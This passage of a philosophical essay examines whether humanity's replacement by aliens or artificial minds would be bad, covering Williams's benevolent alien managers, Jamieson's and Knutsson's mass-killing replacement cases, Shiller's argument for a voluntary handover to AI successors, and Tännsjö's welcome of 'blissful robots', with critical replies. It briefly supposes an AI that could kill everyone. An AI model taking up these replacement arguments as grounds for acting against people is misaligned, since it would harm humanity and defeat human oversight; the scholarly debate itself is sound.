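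One difficulty is that the newcomers have preferences too. A commenter on *Alignment and succession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that if everyone should simply pursue their own desires, AI researchers will build powerful machines because they want to, and the machines will then take over because they want to. Similarly, if Neanderthals wanted to keep a valley and modern humans wanted to settle it, their desires alone would not determine who should have it.

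Adams's view is more restricted than the one the commenter attacks. He thinks a good person may burden others for the sake of what they love only if they have a right to, and that even the best result does not excuse injustice to individuals. A Neanderthal would have had a right to fight off an attack on her family, but her love of her own kind would not have entitled her to kill strangers who were only passing through.

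## Benevolent aliens who would manage or remove humanity

Everyone who now judges the end of the Neanderthals belongs to the side that survived. Bernard Williams's essay *The Human Prejudice* (2006), published three years after his death, ends with a thought experiment that puts the reader in the Neanderthals' position.

Most of the essay is about animals. Critics of how people treat them, above all the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer, use the word "speciesism" for favouring human beings because they are human, and they compare it to racism and sexism. Williams thought the comparison was mistaken because members of an oppressed race can demand reasons for their treatment, while no other animal on Earth can ask for a justification or understand one. The only question about animals is therefore how we should treat them, but that would not be the only question about aliens who could argue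 with us.

### From invaders to managers

Some of Williams's visitors simply want to destroy us, as in the film *Independence Day*. He found this case easy because we would try to defend ourselves. He took a similar view of the aliens in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. Nozick argued that if we may eat animals because we are smarter than they are, then visitors who are smarter than us by the same margin may eat us. Williams replied that this is at most an objection to one defence of eating meat, and perhaps a weak objection. A meat-eater might care about how much an animal understands, not how far it falls below us, and the visitors' arrival would not change how much humans understand. He also thought it would be crazy to debate the aliens' rights when they were proposing to eat us. He quoted the nineteenth-century egoist Max Stirner, who said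 he defended "not my right, but myself" against an attacking tiger.

Our readiness to fight invaders is poor evidence about species-neutrality, because a man can fight off a tiger without believing that his survival is better for the world than the tiger's meal.

Williams next imagined aliens who are kind but revolting. Their faces seethe with what seem to be worms, and they want to live closely with us. Some philosophers would say that their kindness matters morally and their looks do not. Williams asked what we should say if the aliens gently aimed to make the whole world more disgusting by our standards. Nobody dies in this case, but it shows that humans might be unable to live with another species even if it has good character and good intentions.

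The aliens who would manage humanity are harder to reject. In Williams's example, they are moderately good-looking, reasonable and extremely benevolent, and they have been far more successful than we have at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much cultural independence or assertiveness on behalf of one's own species makes a society unstable. They would therefore painlessly rid us of our prejudices and, where necessary, some of our cultural peculiarities. Williams asked whether opponents of speciesism would want us to join these aliens on principle, and not merely because we could not beat them.

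### Collaborators and resisters

Williams expected the threatened humans to split into collaborators and resisters, with the resisters organising under slogans such as "Defend humanity". He thought that utilitarians, who judge acts by their effects on everyone's welfare, would probably collaborate. He compared the resisters to a people, such as the Basques, who defend their identity against a group that wants to absorb them. One difference is that humans and aliens, unlike modern humans and Neanderthals, could not have children together.

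The collaborators would need arguments that the aliens could also accept. Williams allowed that there might be moral principles that all rational beings share, but he doubted that two very different species could always work out from them how to live together. At best, the two species might be able to agree to leave each other alone. If they did have to live together, the shared principles might not protect human customs, since the aliens would know from long experience that tolerating prejudices like ours leads to injustice. Williams granted that the collaborators would be right on those assumptions.

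Williams then supposed that the aliens, still benevolent and fair-minded, might come to understand that our prejudices can't be reformed and that this part of the universe won't get better until we are gone. He did not say that they would have to think this, or that the collaborators would have to agree. But collaborators who were reluctant to agree could not rule out that their reluctance was, in their own terms, "just another self-serving prejudice". He thought the only question left would then be "Which side are you on?"

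### The argument in steps

Williams's reasoning can be laid out in six steps:

1. The universe has no point of view, so nothing is important or unimportant to it. Things matter only to beings who care about them.
2. People who favour human beings therefore need not claim that humans are more important absolutely. It is enough that humans are more important to us.
3. Loyalty to one's species is an intelligible ethical idea, as loyalty to a people or a culture is.
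4. We already act on it whenever we help someone simply because "it's a human being".
5. Anyone who rejects this loyalty on principle has to judge by standards that fair-minded aliens could share.
6. Aliens who knew us well and applied those standards might conclude that we should go, and the person who rejects loyalty would have no secure ground for disagreeing.

It follows that anyone who gives up species loyalty must be ready to agree to humanity's removal in some circumstances. Williams meant this as an argument against giving it up.

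### Importance to the universe and importance to us

Williams first attacked what he called absolute importance. He found the idea in Renaissance writers who celebrated human dignity, and also in Martin Luther, who thought humanity wretchedly fallen but still a central concern of God's. He suspected that even Bertrand Russell, who lamented our tininess in a vast universe, kept part of this belief, because someone who feels that human life fails a test of cosmic significance assumes that such a test exists.

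Williams used the same point against Singer, who holds that killing a human being is usually worse than killing an animal because humans are usually persons, with self-awareness, rationality and a moral sense. Williams asked why those properties should count if being human does not. One answer is that we value them, but we also value human beings. Another is that a world containing those properties is simply better, which Williams thought implied that the universe was on our side.

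This also challenges species-neutrality, because a follower of Williams can ask from whose point of view the two outcomes are equally good. If the only possible answer is "ours", and human beings are more important to us, then the human outcome seems better from the only point of view there is. There would then be no distinction between a better outcome and one that we have partial reasons to prefer.

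But people can draw that distinction without taking the point of view of the universe. A mother who wants her daughter to win a scholarship can also ask whom she would choose if she were judging the applications fairly, and both her wish and her question come from a human point of view. The philosopher Ned Hettinger makes a similar point in his teaching notes, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*. Someone who judges that humans are not more important than other species does so from a human point of view, just like someone who judges that humans are more important.

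Williams's defenders concede part of this. According to *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau 2016), Williams would have no real argument with someone who valued sentience and rationality but not humanity as such. He would only point out that these values have no firmer foundation than loyalty to humanity does. If so, the first step gives neither side an advantage.

The Oxford bioethicist Julian Savulescu argues that we have a reason to relieve pain because pain is bad, whether or not we disapprove of it, but that belonging to a species gives us no comparable reason. Patrone (2013), in *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’*, considers Savulescu's 2010 critique the most thorough attack on Williams's argument. Grau replies that Savulescu assumes a kind of reason that Williams argued against for decades, one that applies to people even if no sound deliberation could lead them to care about it. Grau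 adds that if there are such reasons, a reason for humans to care about humanity might be among them. This is a fair reply, but it shows only that such a reason is possible.

Williams also criticised the ideal observer that many utilitarians use to describe impartiality, who knows of all the suffering in the world and takes it all on equally. He thought that doing this even for a few seconds would be an unendurable nightmare, and that if we really guided our actions by this observer's view, we would annihilate the planet, along with any others that contained similar suffering. Singer and Savulescu objected that he had left out happiness. Singer wrote that only an extreme pessimist would expect an observer who took account of both happiness and suffering to want the world destroyed.

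Grau defends Williams by arguing that any observer who resembled us would be in such torment that the world's pleasures would be little consolation. He compares the scene in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* in which Alyosha refuses to torture one child to death to make humanity happy. But a judge can compare two futures without feeling everything in them, just as a doctor can tell which of two patients is in more pain without sharing it. And if the observer's horror were a good reason to reject a human future, it would also be a good reason to reject any alien future that contained suffering, so an empty universe would be better than either.

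### Is loyalty to a species a good reason?

Williams argued that we already act on species loyalty. For example, if we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we send all the help we can without asking what they are like. Hettinger objects that we would not do the same if we heard that the person inside was in a permanent vegetative state. Savulescu similarly argues that we show what we really value when we disconnect the feeding tubes of patients with severe brain damage. Grau answers with Cora Diamond's example that we do not eat our dead. Respect for rationality or sentience does not easily explain this custom, because the dead have neither. In *Our Fellow Creatures*, McMahan (2005) accepts that such customs are hard to justify by looking only at individuals' own characteristics, but asks whether this discredits that approach or the customs.

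The examples on both sides suggest that people ordinarily give some weight to being human but don't treat it as decisive in every case. This is enough to support Williams's claim that species loyalty is coherent and familiar. It doesn't show that the loyalty is justified, since loyalty to a race is also coherent and familiar.

Williams saw a difference between racism and favouring humans. Racists who had to defend themselves rarely said just "he's black". They made claims about intelligence or character that were false but at least the right kind of claim to be a reason. People who favour humans openly give "it's a human being" as their reason and seem to need no further justification. Savulescu replied that this is an accident of history, because a racist could also treat race as basic and offer no excuses. Grau says that Williams was describing how these attitudes have actually worked,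 and points out that Williams denied that the difference proves there is nothing wrong with species loyalty. But then the difference can't justify that loyalty either. A racist who stopped lying about other races and simply preferred his own would be more honest but no better justified.

A defender of species loyalty therefore has to explain why it is an acceptable kind of loyalty. In *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) imagine two strangers drowning on one side of a pier and your brother on the other, when you can't reach both sides in time. Most people think you may save your brother. If the single swimmer is instead a stranger of your own race, your shared race doesn't justify letting two people drown. Pugh and colleagues conclude that partiality is justified only when it rests on an attachment that is valuable in some way.

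McMahan doubts that membership of a species is such an attachment. He accepts that special relations can give people reasons, as the relation between parent and child clearly does. But he thinks that belonging to the same animal kingdom clearly does not, and that race is a pernicious basis for loyalty. He thinks species is similar to race, because both are matters of ancestry, genes or the capacity to interbreed. He adds that most humans are strangers to each other, and that some have cognitive impairments so severe that they cannot share our values any more than animals can. He considers whether species loyalty might still be useful, as some people think national loyalty is, because it encourages us to care for vulnerable humans. He believes that it does more harm than good overall, given how many animals suffer because we discount their interests.

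Grau thinks that McMahan's kind of objection relies on the wrong idea of a human being. The idea people care about is an everyday one, much older than genetics, of a kind of creature whose life we share. Savulescu imagined discovering that half of all humans are made of silicon instead of carbon. He expected us not to mind much, and inferred that species does not matter to us. Grau agrees that we would not mind, but thinks this is because we would still count our silicon neighbours as human.

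Counting silicon neighbours as human because they share our life makes species loyalty more attractive, but weakens it as an objection to replacement. By the same reasoning, aliens who had lived among us for a thousand years, married us and argued with us might also come to count as human. Someone loyal to humanity in this sense could accept those aliens outliving *Homo sapiens*. They would still have a reason to object to successors who were strangers to us, but their loyalty would not be to a biological species.

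Diamond (2018), in *Bernard Williams on the Human Prejudice*, argues that some critics, including Singer and McMahan, have misunderstood Williams's essay, and connects it with his wider criticisms of moral theory. Williams did not accept that every ethical attitude needs a theory to justify it, so a critic who asks which property of *Homo sapiens* earns our loyalty is asking for the kind of justification that he said we cannot have and do not need. This is a reasonable complaint about critics who treat his essay as a failed attempt to find such a property. But Williams also wrote that people can argue about the merits of any loyalty to a group, and he acknowledged the lies, coercion and violence that often go with such loyalties. By his own standards, then, it is fair to ask whether species loyalty is a good loyalty.

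Other philosophers have defended loyalty to humans without relying on Williams's aliens. Kieran Setiya argues in *Humanism* (2019) that we have a reason to care about our fellow humans that does not extend to other animals. Someone could accept this and still think that we owe intelligent aliens as much as we owe each other.

Williams noticed that critically minded people tend to oppose group loyalty in dominant groups but approve of it, up to a point, in subordinate ones. Humanity is dominant on Earth but would be subordinate under alien management. A reader who sympathises with the human resisters may therefore be siding with the underdog, and might also side with a weak alien species resisting management by humans.

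### Must someone who rejects species loyalty collaborate?

Singer accepts the conclusion that Williams thought damaging. In a 2009 reply that Grau quotes, he calls it fanciful to imagine that a fair and well-informed judge could find our removal necessary. But if it were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, he says, we should reject the instinct to back our own tribe and answer, "I'm on the side that does what is right."

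Singer was just as direct in *Peter Singer on Utilitarianism, Influence, and Controversial Ideas* (2023), an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen for Conversations with Tyler. Cowen said he knew of no utilitarian who would fight on the aliens' side, and Singer replied that he would. At first he required that the aliens be wiser than us, give human interests full weight, and be right that a better world required us to go. Cowen then asked about aliens who were merely happier than us and would make better use of the Earth. Singer still took their side, because more happiness is better whoever has it, though he objected to talk of sides, which he thought suited football teams. He said he would not know what to do if there were no common measure of human and alien happiness.

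According to Grau, Savulescu argues that a human may resist a superior being who tries to kill them for the sake of a better world, because self-interest can give a person reasons that are independent of morality. Grau objects that this doesn't answer Williams's question, which was whether people who reject species loyalty could justify resistance in moral terms. Savulescu lets them resist only by setting morality aside. Elsewhere Savulescu allows that we might have reason to save or create vastly superior lives instead of continuing the human line.

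Singer and Savulescu both overlook, or decline to use, a moral reply that doesn't depend on loyalty to humans. Someone can reject species loyalty without becoming a utilitarian. They may believe it is wrong to kill any person, or to alter a person's mind without consent, whatever that person's species. Aliens could share this principle, and it would forbid them to remove us however much good they expected to do.

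We can test whether such a principle is a disguised preference for humans by reversing the roles. Suppose humans are the wise managers and we find a quarrelsome alien species that will never overcome its prejudices. If we think it would be wrong for us to remove them, our objection to being removed ourselves does not depend on our being the victims. Williams might answer that farsighted aliens could regard our belief in individual rights as one more human peculiarity. Even if they did, wise aliens' disagreement would not by itself show that the belief is a prejudice, and a person can hold a principle without being certain of it. The sixth step therefore overlooks that someone who gives up species loyalty can still have other grounds for resisting.

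The loyalist also faces a version of the problem. Grau says that being human can matter morally, but he leaves open when and how much, and he allows that a non-human might sometimes have a moral status equal to or higher than a human's. If humanity could survive only by keeping billions of gentle aliens in permanent agony, a moderate loyalist might agree that it should not survive. Only someone whose loyalty to humanity outweighs everything else can promise to resist no matter what is at stake, and Williams gave no argument for a loyalty that strong.

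Williams ended by suggesting that hopes for self-improvement can be close to self-hatred when people try to justify every aspect of humanity to a higher authority. Pugh and colleagues, writing about biomedical enhancement, reply that wanting to improve ourselves need not express hatred of what we are. This reply is harder to apply to a collaborator who agrees to our removal, but even she could agree with great sorrow, and only because she believes others would otherwise suffer more.

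Grau doubts that argument will completely resolve the dispute. He thinks that when one philosopher rejects a theory because its conclusion seems absurd and another accepts the conclusion, they differ in sensibility and in how much they trust moral theory to correct ordinary attitudes. That may be true of Williams and Singer, but many readers have no settled sensibility of either kind. They recoil from the aliens without knowing why, and varying the details of the case can help them identify what they object to.

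### Separating what the aliens take away

Aliens who manage humanity take away our self-government and part of our culture. If they then remove us, we also go extinct. Other versions of the thought experiment vary one or two of these losses at a time.

| Version | Self-government | Culture | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams's managers | Lost | Partly lost | Kept |
| Governors who leave our customs alone | Lost | Kept | Kept |
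| Neighbours whose way of life we freely adopt | Kept | Largely lost | Kept |
| Aliens who secretly make everyone infertile | Lost over whether to have children | Kept until the last human dies | Lost |
| Settlers who arrive after a natural extinction | Kept to the end | Ends, unless the settlers take it up | Lost |

Someone who objects as strongly to the governors as to the managers probably cares most about self-government. That objection doesn't bear on replacement, since humanity survives in both cases. The neighbours case tests whether people still find a loss of culture disturbing when nobody imposes it. Human cultures have often changed beyond recognition through trade, migration and fashion, and people who regret this do not usually think anyone was wronged. The secret infertility is painless and kills nobody, but the aliens take a decision that was ours to make, so an objection to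 it may be an act verdict about consent.

Williams's final case is a poor test of species-neutrality for two further reasons. He did not say who, if anyone, would live on Earth after our removal, so it is a replacement case only if we add successors. He also imagined that things would be better without us. Someone who says "it would be better, but I will fight them anyway" accepts at least as much about the outcome as species-neutrality requires.

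The case of the alien settlers avoids most of these complications. In one future, a natural and painless condition makes everyone infertile, and the last humans die of old age. A century later, a small alien ship reaches the empty Earth. The travellers' descendants number in the billions, and they live as well and for as long as humans would have. In the other future, humans recover their fertility and flourish, while the travellers find the planet occupied, fly on and die in space. Nobody manages, deceives or kills anyone in either future. Species-neutrality implies that the two futures are equally good, apart from the few lives on the ship.

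It matters that the travellers would otherwise have died out. Cowen asked Singer whether our extinction would be less of a tragedy if there were many intelligent aliens too far away ever to reach us. Singer said the loss would be just the same. His answer agrees with Greaves's condition on replacement cases.

Williams's closing question no longer applies in the settlers' story, because the last humans and the settlers never meet and there is no struggle in which to take a side. A reader who fiercely resisted before may now find little left to resist. Another may still wish that humans had recovered. Williams would have accepted that wish, since on his view human beings are simply more important to us. But wishing it for that reason is not the same as claiming that the settlers' world is worse.

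The wish might instead be about what humans left unfinished. We can test this by imagining that the settlers learn to read our books, continue our science and play our music. If the reader's regret shrinks a great deal, most of it was about human projects and not about the species that began them. If it doesn't shrink at all, the reader is attached to human beings themselves, or believes that their lives have a value that no settler's life could have.

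## A painless handover to happier minds

In a handover, humans choose to bring about their own replacement by happier beings. The alien settlers, by contrast, live as well as humans would have lived, and no human chooses their arrival. A handover could happen if somebody killed everyone painlessly and put happier beings in their place, or if people stopped having children and left the Earth to minds they had built.

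### Killing everyone and starting again

In *Utilitarianism and the morality of killing* (1984), the American philosopher Dale Jamieson described what he called the Replacement Argument. It purports to show that a utilitarian "cannot object to painlessly killing everyone now alive", as long as equally happy people who would not otherwise have existed take their place. If only total welfare matters, the new people's happiness makes up for what the dead have lost.

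The same reasoning comes up in debates about farm animals. According to *Jamieson on (pp. 127-131)*, lecture notes on a later book, Singer thinks it may be permissible to kill a happy animal painlessly if another takes its place, because a utilitarian cares about the total value in the world and not about who enjoys it. The philosopher Tom Regan disagrees because he thinks an animal's right to life is as strict as a human's.

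Jamieson's newcomers are people, so humanity survives the killing. Whatever horrifies a reader about his case, it isn't the loss of our species.

The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2017) describes two cases in which the newcomers need not be human. In Suboptimal Earth, someone can kill all humans, or all sentient beings on the planet, and replace them with genetically modified organisms, brains in vats or sentient machines, so that the future contains more total welfare, though perhaps only slightly more. In Suboptimal Paradise, the world is already a paradise without suffering, and someone can kill everyone in it and replace them with beings who have slightly more total welfare. The killing is harder to accept in this second case, because nobody can defend it by pointing to how badly life on Earth goes. Each newcomer need not be happier than the person who died in either case, since having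 more newcomers also raises the total.

Knutsson uses these cases to compare two theories. Traditional utilitarianism holds that an act is right if and only if no available alternative would produce a greater sum of happiness minus suffering. Negative utilitarianism holds that we should only minimise suffering. Philosophers have objected since the 1950s that a negative utilitarian who could painlessly kill everyone would have to do it, because the dead do not suffer. Many of them prefer traditional utilitarianism partly for this reason. Knutsson replies that their own theory also recommends killing everyone in some situations. A set of invented numbers shows how the two theories come apart:

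| Future | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity continues | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Someone kills us and successors follow | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| Someone kills us and nobody follows | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A traditional utilitarian must choose the successors, while a negative utilitarian must choose the empty world. If the empty world is not an option, the negative utilitarian would not replace humanity, because doing so would triple the suffering. In that case, traditional utilitarianism approves of killing everyone and negative utilitarianism does not. Knutsson concludes that such cases are at least as persuasive against traditional utilitarianism as against negative utilitarianism. He is comparing the two theories, not arguing that anyone should be replaced.

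### Three replies for utilitarians

A utilitarian can accept the result. In *How do most utilitarians feel about "replacement" thought experiments?*, richard_ngo (2019) asked readers of an online forum whether they would accept it for Suboptimal Earth, and some said yes. Knutsson thinks negative utilitarians find the result easier to accept. People already approve of some killing that prevents harm, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots someone who is about to commit murder. Killing people to create happier ones has no such familiar counterpart.

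The point about Suboptimal Paradise is a good one, but negative utilitarianism also implies that it would be right to kill everyone in a near-perfect world to prevent some mild and brief suffering. We wouldn't kill one person to spare him a headache. Knutsson also favours negative utilitarianism because he doesn't believe in positive welfare. He reports that even after major accomplishments his main feeling has been relief. If he is right, successors could at best be less badly off than we are, and having no successors would be better than having any who suffer. Most people would describe their best moments differently, and he grants that the disagreement may come down to how we label experiences.

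Another reply is that killing everyone would rarely be best in practice. People with radical aims usually achieve more by compromising with others than by fighting them. An artificial intelligence built to replace us might also go wrong, and fill space with suffering or leave it empty. Knutsson accepts all this but says negative utilitarians can reply in much the same way. Killing everyone without replacement would be very hard, since a nuclear war would probably leave survivors and it would be extremely difficult to kill everyone with a pathogen. An artificial intelligence might manage it, but it might also spread through space and create many more beings that can suffer, which a negative utilitarian would dread.

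This reply is reassuring about what utilitarians will do, but it is a weak defence of their theory. It makes the wrongness of killing eight billion people depend on a forecast, and a powerful, confident dictator might forecast differently. It also doesn't answer the thought experiments, which stipulate that the killing would produce the best result.

Utilitarians can also say that we should follow rules or develop characters that rule out mass killing, because people who calculate in every case tend to produce worse results. Knutsson objects that this leaves the test of right action unchanged. If killing everyone would produce the most welfare, it would still be right, even if a well-trained utilitarian could never bring herself to do it. He adds that the best character for most people might not be the best for a president, and that a utilitarian might be expected to calculate when the stakes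 are enormous. His objection doesn't apply to rule utilitarians, who think an act is wrong if the best set of rules forbids it, but they have given up the theory he was attacking.

Someone who finds all three replies inadequate could reject traditional utilitarianism and still believe that the successors' world would be better than ours.

### Stepping aside

Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), reaches the successors' world without killing anyone. His argument can be set out in six steps:

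1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we wish. They could be conscious, fall in love, write novels and enjoy the beauty of a theorem.
2. It will be comparatively easy to spare these minds our worst traits, such as cruelty, desires that nothing can satisfy, and bodies that wear out.
3. If a comparatively small sacrifice on our part would make later generations much better off, we should make it, even if that changes who will exist. He calls this the Future Beneficence Principle.
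4. Resources are finite, and the land, energy, effort and raw materials that support human lives could support much better artificial ones.
5. Humanity could die out at a comparatively low cost to the people alive at the time. They could raise artificial children instead of biological ones, or each generation could be much smaller than the last.
6. So once such minds are possible, we should bring about our own extinction and leave our resources to them.

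Shiller rules out bringing about extinction by force or suicide, and he would not bar anyone from having children. He takes no position on whether we would be obliged to step aside, saying only that it would be the "good and decent thing" for us to do as a species. He expects the last humans to have each other and their artificial children for company.

Shiller compares his principle to Savulescu's principle that parents should choose, from the children they could have, the one who can expect the best life. If this applies to embryos, Shiller sees no reason not to apply it to a choice between a biological child and an artificial one. He relies on his own principle because it covers all later generations as well as the next. A utopia that lasted forever would give us a much stronger reason to step aside than one happy child would.

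### Is failing to help like doing harm?

The Future Beneficence Principle is the main moral premise of the argument, and Shiller defends it by comparing it with a more widely accepted one. Under the Future Nonmaleficence Principle, we should not benefit ourselves by doing far greater harm to future generations. This too applies even if our choice affects who will exist. For instance, it would be wrong to go on warming the planet for our own benefit, even though the people born into the hotter world would not otherwise have existed. Shiller argues that anyone who accepts this should also accept that we ought to help future generations.

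One could object that doing harm is worse than allowing it. He finds that distinction suspect in general, and thinks its appeal comes from the difference between intending a harm and merely foreseeing it. Neither of his principles mentions intentions, so that difference can't distinguish them.

Another way is to say that we must not lower anyone's welfare but need not raise it. Shiller answers that our choices about the distant future usually don't raise or lower any particular person's welfare. They determine which group of people will exist and how well off that group will be. A ban on lowering welfare must then be a ban on choosing the worse-off group, which seems to be the same as a requirement to choose the better-off one.

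He also points out that most policies with large effects on the future do both good and harm, so we could hardly ever act if only the harm counted. This is true, but it shows only that benefits must count for something. If every unit of harm counted as much as two units of benefit, large enough benefits could still justify a policy, and we would have a much weaker reason to create happier beings than to avoid creating miserable ones.

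The comparison also assumes that climate damage is wrong because it reduces welfare. Someone might think instead that future people, whoever they turn out to be, have a right to a habitable planet, and that ruining the planet would violate this right. Nobody has a right to be replaced by someone happier, and machines we decline to build have no rights. On this view, refusing to step aside wrongs nobody, unlike the harmful policy, so a reader can accept one principle without the other.

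### Objections that Shiller answers

Shiller considers the objection that imperfection is good for us. If we got whatever we wanted, our lives might be happy but meaningless, and some achievements are valuable because we could have failed. He agrees, but replies that we could give artificial minds whatever imperfections would do them good, such as mortality, gambling problems or failure in love. It would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had given us exactly the right amount of misery, and we do not behave as if it had. Parents, for example, do not teach their children to waste money so that financial security will mean more to them later.

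He also considers whether we could improve human beings instead. He thinks building good lives from scratch would probably be easier, since our bodies were not designed for repair and our traits depend on complicated interactions between genes and environment. Even perfected humans would need food and space, and an artificial population might need far less of both. This reply depends on predictions about technology. Machines may become much more capable without anyone learning how to make them happy, and medicine may by then have made human lives much better.

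The last objection Shiller discusses is that humans add to the diversity of the world, as gorillas and blue whales do. He has several replies. Artificial minds could be more varied than humans, who all have much the same bodies and goals. Humans have done great damage to natural diversity, and a large artificial population could live well on part of the Earth's resources while the rest of the planet returned to nature. It may be unfair to create people with worse lives just to make the world more varied. And if diversity does require humans, we could keep a token number in small communities.

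These replies do not fit together well. If it is unfair to create worse-off beings for the sake of variety, it is presumably also unfair to the token humans. Shiller also says in a footnote that it is about equally plausible that we should eradicate all animal life, because wild animals suffer so much. That is hard to reconcile with returning land to nature. The footnote shows, though, that he isn't singling out humans. His argument applies to any creature whose resources could support a much better life, including an early generation of artificial minds if a later one would be much happier.

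Shiller acknowledges that anyone who finds the conclusion unacceptable can take the argument to show that one of its assumptions is false. A sceptic could deny that we can make artificial minds, or that we could ever know we had made them. Shiller calls this very reasonable, particularly the point about knowledge, but thinks it a precarious basis for a moral objection because science might one day remove the doubt. A sceptic could also say that humans have a value their successors would lack, but he finds no good candidate for it, since it would be ad hoc to treat being natural as a great virtue. Or a sceptic could say that we owe future generations very little, which he regards as an extreme view.

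### Objections that he leaves open

The voluntary version may never reach extinction. Suppose that 99% of eight billion people choose to have no children and the other 1% have two per couple. Every later generation would still have about 80 million people, roughly the population of Germany. To end this population, someone would have to pressure people who wanted families, and then the harm would no longer be small. Even if everyone took part and each generation were half the size of the last, going from eight billion people to one would take about 33 generations, or a thousand years, and each generation would have to make the same choice.

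The token population does not fit the conclusion either. Suppose the Earth's resources produce 60 units of welfare a year if humans use all of them and 90 if successors do. Leaving humans 1% of the resources would produce 89.7, so removing those last humans would add only 0.3 of the possible 30-unit gain. Since the Future Beneficence Principle applies only to great improvements, it supports making humanity very small but gives little support to ending it. A traditional utilitarian would still want the last 0.3, but for someone who reasons as Shiller does, the best result may be one in which humanity survives and so is not replaced.

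The case for a handover also depends on how likely the successors are to be conscious. With the same figures, and no welfare at all if the machines feel nothing, a handover has the higher expected welfare only if the chance that they are conscious is above two in three. But if artificial minds used resources so efficiently that they would produce 900 units instead of 90, any chance above one in fifteen would be enough. Someone who simply maximised expected welfare would then replace humanity with machines even if they were probably not conscious. Most people would want far better evidence before taking an irreversible step, and Shiller does not say how much we should require.

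The last humans may also lose more than Shiller allows. He considers whether they would be lonely or in despair, but people can lose something that matters to them without despairing. A couple who wanted a biological child give up a great deal if they have none, however fond they become of an artificial one. The online post *why i am not a successionist* objects to replacement out of a preference for one's own kind, and rejects sterilising or killing one's relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place. Shiller rejects both sterilisation and killing, so the comparison is unfair to him. A closer one would be a family that is free to have children but is told that it would be more decent not to. Shiller compares attachment to our species with bias in favour of our own race or sex, but attachment to one's own family is not usually a prejudice. Parents who raised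 artificial children from infancy might come to love them just as much, and then this objection would be much weaker.

*Eigenism* (2026) objects to what it calls the "temptation of replacement". If the resources needed to sustain one fragile human life could support many contented digital minds, utilitarian reasoning seems to favour the digital minds. *Eigenism* connects this with Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, according to which a vast population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with wonderful lives. It argues that individuals, human or artificial, have the most moral weight when they bring something irreplaceable to their community. This is a good reason not to fill the world with billions of interchangeable copies, but Shiller does not propose copies. His successors would have better lives than ours and could be more varied, and in time each might become irreplaceable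 to the others.

Finneron-Burns goes further and holds that it is no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans to go extinct, because our kinship with other humans matters to us. That explains why we would prefer human successors to artificial ones, but not why a planet full of happy artificial minds should be no better than an empty one. Their happiness matters to them, and we can care about it too.

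Others would accept successors only as a last resort. Lavazza and Vilaça think that we should preserve humanity, but that successors who could preserve what is valuable about us might be useful if climate change or an incurable virus brought us close to extinction. *why i am not a successionist* likewise says it would be understandable to be glad of artificial successors if our end were inevitable. These writers agree with Shiller that artificial lives could have value, but not that we should make way for them.

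### Tännsjö's starry sky

The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, a traditional utilitarian, thinks we should welcome our replacement. In a 2016 newspaper article, which Knutsson quotes in his own translation, Tännsjö says it is good that old and tired people die and give way to new generations who see the world with fresh eyes. He then imagines beings who are wiser and more peaceful than us, have a greater appetite for life and could cope better with threats to their existence, and asks why we would not step down for them too. He guesses that genetically improved people would come first and artificial intelligences later. He pictures a night sky in which "each light that twinkles towards you is a blissful robot", and hopes we can rejoice with those who will take our place.

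In *Who Cares?*, Tännsjö (2021) says that dying early would be bad because he would lose happy years, but he does not think that being the last human would make his death any worse in itself. He then supposes that a posthuman species will follow him. Its members are happier and more intelligent than we are, and they need fewer resources because they are smaller. He has a strong intuition that it would be all right for humanity to end with him, because what counts is happiness, "regardless of how it is instantiated".

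He does care whether humanity goes extinct. In the same article, he argues that we should go to great lengths to save humanity from global heating, and that even a global despotism would be worth enduring if nothing else worked. He finds human extinction "without a better replacement" sad, so he, like Tonn, can dread our extinction and still be species-neutral.

His comparison with ordinary generations is less convincing. Old people die whether or not anyone replaces them, and they usually leave behind children who know their stories and speak their language. Both facts make it easier to accept being replaced. But in a handover, too, the last humans could die of old age, and their artificial children could speak their language and remember them. Knutsson notes that, as far as he knows, Tännsjö has not defended killing everyone to make way for successors, and that Tännsjö may be thinking of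 a peaceful and gradual change.

### What the route changes

Suppose humanity could end in one of two ways, both of which leave the Earth to the same artificial minds. In the first, a killer takes away the remaining years of everyone alive, without their consent. In the second, a peaceful handover, the last generation has no children, people live out their lives, and each of them can refuse to take part. In both cases, humanity's unfinished projects pass to the successors or to nobody, and the successors then live the same lives in the same numbers.

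For a traditional utilitarian, the peaceful route may even be worse than the killing. If the last generation dies out steadily over 80 years, humans will use about half of the Earth's resources over that time. The delay therefore loses about 40 years' worth of the extra happiness that the successors would have had by taking over at once. Almost everyone would still think the peaceful route right and the killing monstrous, so they must be judging by something other than total happiness.

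The route and the kind of successor can also vary separately:

| | Somebody kills everyone now alive | Everyone now alive dies naturally |
|---|---|---|
| New humans follow | Jamieson's Replacement Argument | Ordinary generations |
| Artificial minds follow | Suboptimal Earth, with machines | Shiller's handover |

Most people accept ordinary generations and reject both kinds of killing, so Shiller's handover is the informative case. Someone who rejects it cannot be objecting to the deaths, since everyone now alive also dies when human children succeed them. They are also unlikely to be objecting to the successors' greater happiness, since parents generally hope their children will be happier than they were. Unless they doubt that a machine could be happy at all, they must object to something else about the successors or the choice to create them, such as the break in human descent or the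 fact that people planned it.

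## Which theories of value call the handover an improvement

Leaving the Earth to artificial minds raises a problem for utilitarians similar to one Robert Nozick described in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He imagined "utility monsters", who gain enormously more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. If only total welfare matters, we should give such a monster everything we have, which Nozick thought unacceptable.

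Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, doubted that anyone could imagine Nozick's utility monster. If billions of people were living on starvation rations, a small part of the monster's food would do them a great deal of good. For the monster to gain more welfare from the food than they would, its life would have to be millions of times as good as any life we know. Parfit thought this weakened Nozick's objection, but added that even an impossible case can partly test a moral principle.

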